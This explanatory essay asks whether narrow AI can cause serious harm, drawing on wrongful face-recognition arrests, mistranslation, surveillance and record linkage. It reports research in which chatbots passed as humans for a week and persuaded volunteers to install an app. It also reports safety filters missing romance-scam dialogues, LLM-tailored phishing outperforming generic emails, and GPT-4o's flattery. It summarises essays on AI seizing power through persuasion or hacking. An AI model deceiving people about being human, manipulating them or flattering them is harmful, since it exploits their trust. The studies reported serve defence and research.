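# Can AI far below general intelligence cause serious harm? Languages, databases and cameras that recognise people

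## What does it mean to say that narrow capabilities are enough for serious harm?

The claim is that programs that can do only one thing, usually called narrow artificial intelligence (AI), can cause death, wrongful imprisonment or the loss of basic freedoms. A program that matches faces, for example, cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey. Public argument about the dangers of AI mostly concerns machines with general intelligence, which could do nearly everything a person can do, but these harms could happen before anyone builds one. The capabilities at issue are command of many languages, searching and joining records, and recognising people by camera.

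The arrest of Angela Lipps is a small, well-documented example. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, detectives ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which matched it to Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. A detective compared the footage with her driving licence and social media pictures and concluded from her features, build and hair that she was the thief. Nobody in the department contacted her. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was minding four children, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers from North Dakota collected her. Her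 bank records showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Fargo police met her and her lawyer on 19 December, and the case ended on Christmas Eve. She had spent just over five months in custody, and she went on to lose her house, car and dog.

Lipps has since sued. According to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026), her complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause (the legal ground for an arrest) without corroborating evidence. Whatever the court decides, nothing in this case required a clever machine. The software's one function was to match faces, and it made a false match.

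### Skill, breadth and autonomy

BBVA OpenMind's *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society* applies the term "AI" by convention to machine vision, speech recognition and pattern recognition, and even to fixed systems of rules that never learn. By that usage, a database program that runs on hand-written rules is AI just as a face matcher is.

A capability is something that a system can do well enough for somebody to rely on it. A *narrow system* is built for one kind of task, such as matching faces or records, and is useless for anything else. *General intelligence* is the ability to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones; a machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs a system and acts on its output, but sometimes one organisation runs the system and another acts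 on the output. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that Fargo's police chief said his department does not "possess" face recognition but can draw on federal systems. In deciding who jailed Lipps, the organisation that counts is the one that acted on the match.

The word "intelligent" tends to combine three properties that vary separately. Skill is how well a system does a task, breadth is how many kinds of task it can do, and autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding each step. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was among the strongest players in the world in November 2022 and could do nothing else. Even at Go, its skill was uneven. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that researchers found a predictable series of moves that led it to blunder as no amateur would,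 and that two years later engineers still could not make it robust against attacks of this kind. A system with high average skill can therefore still make errors that a person would never make, and an operator who has seen only its average performance has little reason to expect them.

A system can act autonomously without broad abilities or much skill. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the Harop, an Israeli flying munition with a ten-foot wingspan and a fifty-pound warhead. It searches an area for up to six hours and destroys any target that meets a set criterion, such as a radar signal resembling that of an anti-aircraft battery. Russell likens the autonomy of such weapons to that of a chess program, which picks its own moves toward a goal that people give it. The software in Fargo lacked even this kind of autonomy, since it only returned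 a name and the police did everything after that.

How much a piece of evidence shows also depends on whether the harm involved a narrow system or a narrow use of a general one. A face matcher is a narrow system, whereas a large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text that reads and writes language) is general even when somebody uses it only to translate. Suppose that a fraudster has a language model translate his letters into Polish and that the victims pay. The letters may have been convincing partly because of what else the model had learned about banks, manners and what a worried customer expects to read. A program that could only translate might have produced letters that nobody believed. So the case would establish that one function was enough, but it would leave open whether a system with only that function would have been.

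An example involving a general-purpose model can still show that narrow capabilities are enough if the harm would remain after replacing the model with a dedicated translation system. That may often be the case, since machine translation, along with speech recognition and the recognition of objects in pictures, made what Russell calls dramatic advances from about 2011, well before general-purpose chatbots existed. But someone has to make that argument for each example.

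### What "enough" means

A narrow capability is enough for serious harm, in the everyday sense of "enough", if it can cause that harm given an operator and conditions that one can name. In the same sense, a match is enough to burn down a barn if the barn is full of dry hay and air can get in. The match doesn't burn the barn down alone, and it would do nothing to wet stone, but that doesn't make matches harmless.

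A capability is sufficient for a harm if, under some set of conditions that does not include general intelligence, the harm happens with the capability and would not have happened without it. Without that last requirement, the definition would also cover things that were present but made no difference, such as a telephone directory in the pocket of a killer who already knew his victim's address. By this definition, one clear case is enough to prove that some narrow capability is sufficient for some serious harm. It does not establish how often the right conditions occur or how large the harm can grow.

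Besides the capability, a harmful system needs access to data or people. The Fargo software could return Lipps's name only because the collection it searched held her picture. A harmful system also needs somebody's purpose or negligence, and there is no sign that anyone in Fargo set out to jail an innocent woman. Finally, it needs a means of acting, which in her case was an affidavit of probable cause and a team of armed marshals.

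The remaining condition is weak correction, which people most easily overlook because corrections usually exist on paper. Clearview AI, a vendor of face recognition, has police agencies acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". Yet a *Washington Post* investigation of January 2025, summarised by Tom's Hardware, documented at least eight wrongful arrests after possible face matches. In every case, investigators had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted seven such arrests in 2024 and found that in at least five of them police made the arrest despite explicit warnings that a match is not probable cause.

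A check can fail if it relies on the error it is meant to catch. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes the case of Jalil Richardson, whom face recognition software in Jacksonville flagged as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed him at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in custody in Charlotte and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. The only other known investigative step was a photo line-up. In a lawsuit over a similar arrest, the ACLU explained why a line-up is a weak check on the software. When the software is wrong, it returns an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Police then put that person's photograph among pictures of people chosen to look like him rather than the culprit, so a witness who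 remembers the culprit is drawn to the face the software picked.

The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided Richardson's case. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the failure to police treating candidate results as probable cause when they are only leads that call for independent investigation. Unlike a line-up, an alibi is independent evidence because it doesn't rely on what a man looks like.

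### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that narrow AI is dangerous may mean that it can seriously harm individuals, that it can harm a whole population, or that it can cause a catastrophe. Evidence that it can harm individuals is not evidence that it can cause a catastrophe. At each level, it also matters whether the harm needs an operator. Somebody always builds the system and switches it on, but a munition that selects its own target acts without anyone deciding the particular case, and an AI that pursued its own ends would act without anyone directing it at all. Narrow systems can plainly act without anyone deciding each case. It is hard to see how they could pursue their own ends, because a program that can only match faces cannot form a plan.

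Serious harm to an individual means death, injury, wrongful detention, ruinous loss or the loss of basic freedoms. The Lipps and Richardson arrests show that narrow AI can cause such harm when a person operates it. Reason reports that the ACLU has listed at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad face matches, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also reports over a dozen. These are only the cases that came to light, so they prove that the harm occurs but give little indication of how common it is. A Harop could cause serious harm without a person deciding the individual case if it mistook a civilian transmitter for an anti-aircraft radar.

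Harm to a population means that one system, or one kind of system, takes freedom, safety or livelihood from a great many people. An operator can cause it deliberately, as when a government watches a minority through cameras and linked records. Russell's example of a population-wide effect that nobody chose is the software that selects what people see on social media. He writes that it is not particularly intelligent but reaches billions of people. Its makers designed it to maximise clicks, and in his account it learned to get more of them by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict, which favours people with extreme opinions. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

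Russell attributes a great deal of harm to software that counts clicks, and the evidence is disputed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a largely admiring review of Russell's book, cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers. It acknowledges that the first study was correlational and that older versions of YouTube's algorithm may have been worse. Russell's mechanism is coherent, and simple software can reach billions of people, but that reach alone doesn't show that it has harmed them on the scale he suggests.

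Catastrophe means mass death, or a society-wide loss of freedom that cannot be reversed for generations. When AI has an operator, an army or government still gives the orders and pays for the system, and the most often described route to catastrophe is through weapons. Russell calls autonomous weapons scalable because none of them needs a human supervisor, so an attacker can do a million times more killing by buying a million times more of them. He adds that they need not be especially intelligent, and that a self-driving car probably has to be smarter. Others fear that automated surveillance would make a dictatorship permanent.

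If nobody is directing a narrow system, the case that it could cause a catastrophe is very weak. Russell himself says that the existential risk from AI does not come primarily from simple-minded killer robots. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the dangers of AI agents, argues that we should watch for an agent that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. That skill depends on many others, including predicting, persuading and manipulating people and groups, and a system that had them all would no longer be narrow. So a catastrophe that nobody directs seems to fall outside the claim almost by definition, unless people have connected a narrow system to something like a nuclear arsenal and it makes an error.

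### Who has argued it

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2014. In *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that an AI could gain power through a single skill if it were good enough at it. An AI that predicted the stock market well could build up vast wealth, one good at manipulation could influence humanity one person at a time, and one good at hacking could take over most of the world's computers.

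Armstrong's argument gives only limited support to the claim that narrow capabilities are enough for serious harm, because it concerns an AI that has reached or passed human level and can copy itself and conceal its intentions. His examples of machines that already outperform people at a single task are the pocket calculator and the chess computer, and neither has gained any power as a result. A trading program that predicts the market better than other traders makes its owner rich, but the owner, or a machine with much broader abilities, is still needed to turn the money into anything else.

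A more recent essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, applies the same argument to persuasion, claiming that an AI could pick one or more human proxies and help them take over a country. The author's friend objects that power resembles an efficient market and that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. The author replies that historical figures have taken over countries, so a superintelligence could too. The disagreement is over whether an advantage in one skill lasts longer than everyone else needs to adjust to it. A list of successful conquerors does not answer that, because it leaves out all those who tried and failed. The AI in this essay is also, once again, a superintelligence rather than a narrow system.

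Russell's argument about surveillance stays closer to existing technology. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on most households, some twenty billion pages by one estimate he cites, and the mostly dull and repetitive work of processing incoming information began to exceed what any human organisation could manage. Software that recognises voices, key words and faces removes that limit, so a state bent on control could watch people as if every citizen had a personal Stasi operative. Part of his forecast concerns systems that understand the content of what people say and do, and the evidence for that part would have to come from more general models. In a later essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes, Russell writes that AI "even in its present state" raises concerns about surveillance and cybercrime, though his chief worry in the book is the control of machines far more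 capable than people. The Slate Star Codex review criticises his treatment of fake videos, biased algorithms, radicalising feeds and lost jobs, but does not dispute the surveillance argument.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a 2023 post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, shifted the discussion from how clever a system is to what people have connected it to. He feared what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. The Fargo case fits this argument rather well, because the face matcher was wrong and had access to marshals through the police.

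Marcus's own evidence concerns a narrow use of a general model. He quotes a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on how language models help criminals write fraudulent messages faster, more convincingly and in larger numbers. He says nobody knows how likely a chain of propaganda and terrorism is to end in the worst outcomes, nuclear war or engineered disease.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, makes this claim most bluntly. It accepts that losing control of AI altogether would take general intelligence, but argues that expertise in one dangerous field is enough for other disasters, much as a toddler with a gun can kill. Because AI has become superhuman in some areas while remaining poor in others, the essay predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one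 dangerous area and mediocre in the rest. If that is right, it weakens the case for making AI safer by keeping it narrow.

The essay's leading example, however, is a "motivated, bad-intentioned expert" who uses a biological model to develop a weapon, and the expert supplies most of what the model lacks, including laboratory skill and the intent to kill. Its present-day examples are the upheaval in the translators' job market and the flattery of GPT-4o, a chatbot that may have played a significant part in several suicides. GPT-4o is a general model, and so are many of the systems now used for translation. The essay is persuasive that single functions can be dangerous, but the examples of systems with only a single function have to come from elsewhere, mainly from cameras and databases.

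### Three questions for any case

A narrow AI system can do only part of the work of causing serious harm, so people have to do the rest. Anyone explaining the harm therefore has to establish what the AI did, what people did, and what would have happened without the AI.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) writes that AI will mostly do things people already do competently, but that a task changes when a machine takes it over, whether in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Software that trades shares is a problem because it is faster than people, even if it is no better at trading. In Fargo, the software probably added scale, by searching more stored faces than any detective could have looked at. People did the rest, which included making the visual comparison, writing the affidavit, making the arrest and failing to make the telephone call.

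The answer to the third question is the counterfactual effect, which is the harm that occurs with the AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. For Lipps, that is nearly all of the harm. Without the search, detectives in North Dakota would have had no reason to think of a grandmother some 1,200 miles away, and she would very probably have spent that autumn at home. It is much harder to say whether face recognition raises the number of innocent people in jail. Without it, the detectives would have relied on tip-offs and eyewitnesses, who also name the wrong person, and might have arrested a different innocent person. A list of wrongful arrests, however long, cannot settle this because it omits the mistakes that police would have made without the software.

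## What harm can a system do with command of many languages?

Fraud by message is mostly conversation, and language and labour have long limited it. A criminal who writes clumsy Japanese will fool few people in Japan. A fraud that depends on trust also takes many hours per victim, and most people a fraudster approaches never pay. Software that writes fluently in many languages weakens both limits. Software with the same skill can also transcribe and translate what a population is saying for an army or police force that cannot follow it.

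A large language model learns to predict the next words in its training text. Because that text is in many languages, the model also learns how expressions in one correspond to expressions in another, so it can take instructions in Chinese and write a letter in Portuguese. Developers then train it to follow instructions and keep up a persona. It has no feelings, but it picks up the wording that people associate with sympathy and trust from the fiction, dialogues and messages of support in its training text.

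A dedicated translation program only translates text that somebody has already written. A narrow system like this can remove the language barrier, but somebody still has to compose the original text. Removing that labour takes a model that can work out what to write next, and the evidence on that comes from general models.

### Romance-baiting and the hours behind each victim

Labour matters most in romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger befriends someone by text message over weeks or months and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment platform. Criminal syndicates run much of it from compounds in Southeast Asia, and many of the people typing the messages are trafficking victims working under threat of violence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of that typing a language model could take over.

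Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 held other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The interviewees described a fraud in three stages. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. In the "line", they message the remaining targets every day to build trust. Senior staff then take over for the "sinker", in which the victim invests, sees fake profits, invests more and eventually finds that they cannot withdraw the money.

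The researchers say that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that software could readily do. That figure is a headcount from one division in Myanmar, where 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on the hook and the line, and other compounds may differ. Still, insiders gave much the same account of the work, which is repetitive and mostly scripted. One survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue after training in how to give the target "emotional value".

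In 34 interviews that covered AI, held from late 2024 onwards, every insider said their scam operation used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their style, draft replies and write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. None described a compound where software ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said that trafficked labour still costs less than automated access to a model, and that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the final stage, known as the sinker.

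So far, the models have mostly added reach and speed. A worker who knows no Italian can now court somebody in Italian. A dedicated translation program could plausibly have made this possible too, although a stiff translation might have spoiled the intimacy the fraud depends on. Romance-baiting also grew into a global industry on human labour, so language models may have made only a modest difference to it up to now. Their potential effect depends on whether they can build a victim's trust without a worker.

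To test this, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was software built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online and did not know that either partner was a machine. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless mobile app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The software succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

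Participants also trusted the software more. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in their average scores on three standard questionnaires about seven times in a thousand. They sent the software between 70% and 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Some had moments of doubt about whether their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that they were talking to a person. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which, though this is easier to do in hindsight.

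With 22 people, 46% and 18% are roughly ten and four installations. Every participant dealt with both partners, so the informative cases are the people who installed one partner's app but not the other's. On an exact test for paired answers, a net difference of six people is significant at the usual 5% level only if nobody installed the human partner's app alone. The result on trust is therefore firmer than the more striking result on compliance.

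The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the software recommended a productivity tool, and some people may simply have preferred the tool. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who lacked a real scammer's months of practice and fear of punishment. The experiment shows that a model can pass as a person for a week and win the trust of educated adults who have agreed to chat. It doesn't show that software would beat an experienced scammer, or that people who install a free app would also hand over their savings.

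In a separate test, three popular safety filters, which developers use to catch harmful content, detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues they were given. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send real victims' messages to outside companies. Instead, they had a language model write 250 seven-day dialogues covering the hook and the line, and specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%. But every flag concerned an innocent remark, such as affectionate teasing that OpenAI's filter classed as harassment, so the researchers counted no detections.

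Meta's filter caught 97.6% of a comparable set of invented tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency. It failed on romance-baiting because the early stages contain only friendly messages, which give no sign of a scam when examined one at a time. This is a problem for any rule that relies on such filters.

### Japan and the language barrier

Japan looks like a natural test of what happens when the language barrier falls. *Phishing* means sending messages that pose as a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money, and for years there was little of it in Japanese. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember of the American security firm Proofpoint says this was because attackers could not write Japanese or make their messages culturally convincing. He says ChatGPT now lets them do both.

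Proofpoint's figures for May 2025 seem to confirm what he said. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May*, the firm counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide that month. It analysed the 240 million that contained sender data and found that 81.4% of them targeted Japanese speakers.

The headline's four fifths applies only to the emails with sender data, not to all the world's scam email. It amounts to about 195 million messages, or a quarter of the 770 million. Japanese speakers' true share of the total could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other emails went to them, to 94%, if all of them did. The emails with sender data may not be typical of the rest, particularly if one gang's software leaves such data in.

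The timing also fits Kalember's explanation poorly. Proofpoint dates the start of the sharp rise in scam emails to around February 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could not have caused it. Volumes then ran at 100 to 200 million a month and did not pass 500 million until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

The later jump fits better with the arrival of CoGUI, a phishing kit (a ready-made package for running fake websites) that criminals have used since at least October 2024. Proofpoint tracked 172 million messages sent through it in January 2025. Criminals typically use the kit in about 50 separate campaigns a month. Proofpoint's Japanese spokeswoman, Yukimi Sota, told reporters that most of the scam emails aimed at Japan came from one cybercrime program that uses Chinese, which is probably the same kit. Volumes fell sharply over the Lunar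 New Year, so people were presumably still running these campaigns themselves.

Most CoGUI campaigns imitated Amazon. A criminal who wants an Amazon account notice in perfect Japanese can copy a real one without using a language model. Kalember gives a better example of where a language model could help. He imagines a criminal posing as a supplier and writing to a Japanese school district to change the supplier's payment details. The letter has to sound right, and the criminal has no original to copy. If language models have changed phishing in Japan, the change should be largest in letters of this kind, but the published totals don't separate them from mass-produced notices.

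Proofpoint sells protection against these emails and gains from alarm about them, which is a stronger reason to doubt its explanation than to doubt its counts. Account theft was doing real damage in Japan. By 16 April 2025, 12 Japanese securities firms had reported fraudulent trades on hijacked accounts, with about $350 million in sales and about $315 million in purchases. These figures are the value of the trades, not the customers' losses. Proofpoint thinks some of the campaigns it observed match the thefts, but the financial regulator's report contained no technical details that could confirm this.

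The Japanese figures are what one would expect if the language barrier had fallen, but they would look much the same if a good phishing kit had become popular among Chinese-speaking criminals. The 81.4% measures whom the emails targeted, not how many of them a language model wrote or whether an ordinary translation program would have worked as well.

### Phishing and persuasion in controlled trials

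In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) directly compared scam emails written by people and by a language model. They divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. An ordinary scam email drew clicks from 12% of its recipients. An email by human experts drew clicks from 54%, as did emails that a model wrote without help. Emails that a model wrote with some human correction drew clicks from 56%.

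The model's emails seem to have worked as well as the experts', but each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed the result by about four percentage points. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the model tailored each email to its recipient using public information about that person, a technique known as spear phishing.

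Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of one university as part of its security training. Emails tailored by a model had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by a model and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did best, persuading 24 of 99 (24%) to click.

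Fluent writing made no difference by itself in this trial, since the two generic emails did about equally well. The improvement came from what the software had found out about each person, which takes searching as well as writing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that machine-written emails inside a large university performed about as well as human-written ones, and better in one scenario. An attacker who already speaks his victims' language gains little from software that can write in it.

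The model was also faster and cheaper. The human expert needed almost 12 hours to produce 100 emails, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The model took about 45 seconds and three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. It got less than half as many clicks per email as the expert, but that would hardly matter to a criminal with thousands of addresses. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

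Some features of the university trial exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, so they may have differed from the other recipients in ways besides the email they got. Among staff with a little information online, the click rate was 12.7% for tailored emails and 7.6% for the model's generic one, while in the overall results tailoring nearly tripled the rate. The university also let all the emails past its spam filter, which a criminal could not count on.

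Other features of the study would make it understate the effect. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from the Berlin institute behind the study, points out that the staff had received a warning and training, and that the researchers used only simple models running on their own machines. It concludes that the true effect is probably larger. It may be, but the spam filter leaves that uncertain, and someone who clicks has not yet given away a password.

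Having more information about someone does not always make a tailored email more effective, either. Staff with the most public information about them clicked least often, at 6.3%. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason. In its survey, 180 American workers judged simulated phishing emails that used up to four levels of detail about their jobs and colleagues. Each added level raised the odds that someone would say they'd open the link by 28%, but details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the results are more useful for explaining clicks than for predicting them.

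In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves. The models also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

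In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7p compared with a conversation about something else, and the model increased it by about 21p.

The models seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true made little difference, because participants mostly couldn't tell. The labour limit applies here too, since even an honest and very skilled person can type only so many arguments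 in 14 minutes.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' influence on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Anyone hoping to change a country's politics this way would have to keep talking to people who may not want to listen. The fading matters less for fraud, because the victim only has to stay convinced until they have paid.

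The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, but a criminal would first have to get his targets to reply. The experiments also used general models with extensive knowledge of British policy and children's charities, whereas a program that could only translate could not have contributed to a debate.

### Turning speech into something that officials can search

A recorded telephone call is of little use to someone who doesn't have time to listen to it or doesn't speak the language. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text by matching stretches of sound to the words they most likely represent, and translation software puts the text into the listener's language. An index then lists every word and the calls it occurs in, so an officer can type in a name or a street and see every conversation that mentions it. With enough examples, a classifier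 can also learn to label conversations by topic or mood. Each step needs only a narrow system, and together these systems let an officer find one sentence among millions of calls that nobody has listened to.

Errors pass from one step to the next. If the speech recognition software gets a word wrong, the translation program will translate the wrong word, often into a natural sentence. A reader who doesn't know the original language can't notice the mistake. The same is true of written messages, as a case from 2017 shows.

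In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. The newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, reported that Facebook's automatic translation had turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. A police spokeswoman confirmed in The Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (2017) that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him shortly afterwards, once they realised their mistake. However, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), an agency report in The Express Tribune, says that police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account.

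If Haaretz's report was accurate, the case supports the claim about narrow systems more directly than any of the evidence on fraud. Facebook's program could only translate, yet its error led to a wrongful, though short, detention. Almost all of the harm came from that error, since an officer who understood the post would have seen only a greeting. As in the Lipps case, a simple check would have prevented the arrest, in this case showing the post to a colleague who could read it.

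The case also shows that when a police force's software mistranslates something, the person under suspicion suffers the consequences. The police therefore have much less reason to find and fix the error than a fraudster, who loses money when an absurd mistake makes the target suspicious.

Better translation would not necessarily make such a system safe. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 article from a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, already used relatively small language models to transcribe intercepted Palestinian conversations in Arabic, translate them into Hebrew, classify them and search them for keywords. According to intelligence sources, the models picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested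 "troublemaking". The army had also used the models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers.

Commanders who wanted this material previously had to know Arabic or go through the unit's language centres. Now they could read it in Hebrew and choose people to arrest from a growing list. One source said a division commander simply wanted 100 arrests a month. The sources said that the models, together with mass surveillance, had significantly increased the number of arrests, and that the models' accuracy was not the most pressing problem. A vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which allows the army to hold a Palestinian without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence, for renewable six-month terms.

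This harm is far more serious than the 2017 arrest, and it can occur even when the software makes no mistakes. It also depends on much more than software. Israel controls the telephone networks in the occupied territories, and its army can detain people there on grounds far too weak for an ordinary criminal court. The army also needs somewhere to store the recordings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, a summary of press investigations, reports that Unit 8200 stored a huge archive of calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare deadly airstrikes and shape operations in the West Bank.

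Most of this comes from anonymous sources, who gave no figures to separate the effect of the language models from that of the army's other surveillance or of the war that began in October 2023. The army declined to answer specific questions but said that professionals oversee its use of technology through a rigorous process to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. That statement does not address the sources' main complaint, which was about how many people the system allowed the army to arrest.

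+972 Magazine's main discovery was that Unit 8200 was building a more general system, a large language model of its own. Commercial models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not the dialects that people speak, so the unit trained its model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful as training data, because they contained everyday speech. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and when the investigation was published it was unclear whether the army was using it. The harms that the sources described therefore came from the smaller and narrower models.

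A large model would let an officer ask a question instead of searching for a word. Ori Goshen is co-head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and some of its employees worked on the project as army reservists. He gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met, which the model could answer from fragments in many sources. Goshen also warned that such models often produce answers that make no sense. A false answer that did make sense would be more dangerous, because an officer would have no obvious reason to question it. If the evidence stayed secret, a detainee would never learn that he was said to have attended a meeting that had not taken place.

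## How easily can a system that searches and joins records find a person?

A transcript of a telephone call is little use to an officer who doesn't know who was speaking. The speaker's name is often in another database, such as the telephone company's list of customers. Connecting the transcript to the name requires *record linkage*, which means deciding that entries in different databases concern the same person. Governments link records to check benefit claims and collect debts, and companies link them to sell people's home addresses.

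If both databases contain a unique number for each person, such as a Social Security number, linking them is trivial. Otherwise, a program compares the fields they have in common, such as name, date of birth and address, and scores how well they match. It usually allows for spelling mistakes and gives more weight to rare values, since two records with the same unusual surname are more likely to belong to the same person than two records with the surname Smith. If the total score passes a threshold, the program links the records. Lowering the threshold misses fewer true matches but joins more records that belong to different people. Such programs are narrow systems, and the simplest follow fixed rules and learn nothing.

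Linking records can also allow *deanonymisation*, which means finding the real identity behind data or an account that carries no name. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, examined hospital records released for statistical purposes. They gave each patient's sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode) but no name. As Hayes (2014) recounts in American Scientist, she linked them to voter registration rolls and found the records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, who confirmed that they were his.

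### Why three ordinary facts single people out

In a hypothetical ZIP code area with 10,000 residents, all under 80, about 84% of residents would be the only person there with their date of birth and sex, if birthdays and ages were evenly spread. Ignoring leap days, there are 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible dates of birth, and two sexes make 58,400 combinations, nearly six for every resident. Each of the other 9,999 residents has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given person's combination, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%.

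*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) compares the number of people with the number of possible combinations of birth date, sex and ZIP code. One voter list covered five ZIP codes, which allowed 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters. According to the *Identifiability Project*, the Data Privacy Lab's summary of Sweeney's work, 87% of people in the whole country probably had a unique combination in the 1990 census. The share was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

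Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found that sex, ZIP code and date of birth singled out 61% of Americans in 1990 and 63% in 2000, much lower than Sweeney's famous 87%. He could not explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that part of it came from the 1990 census data. The full results were not available by ZIP code, and the smaller sample that was available gave ages only in five-year bands.

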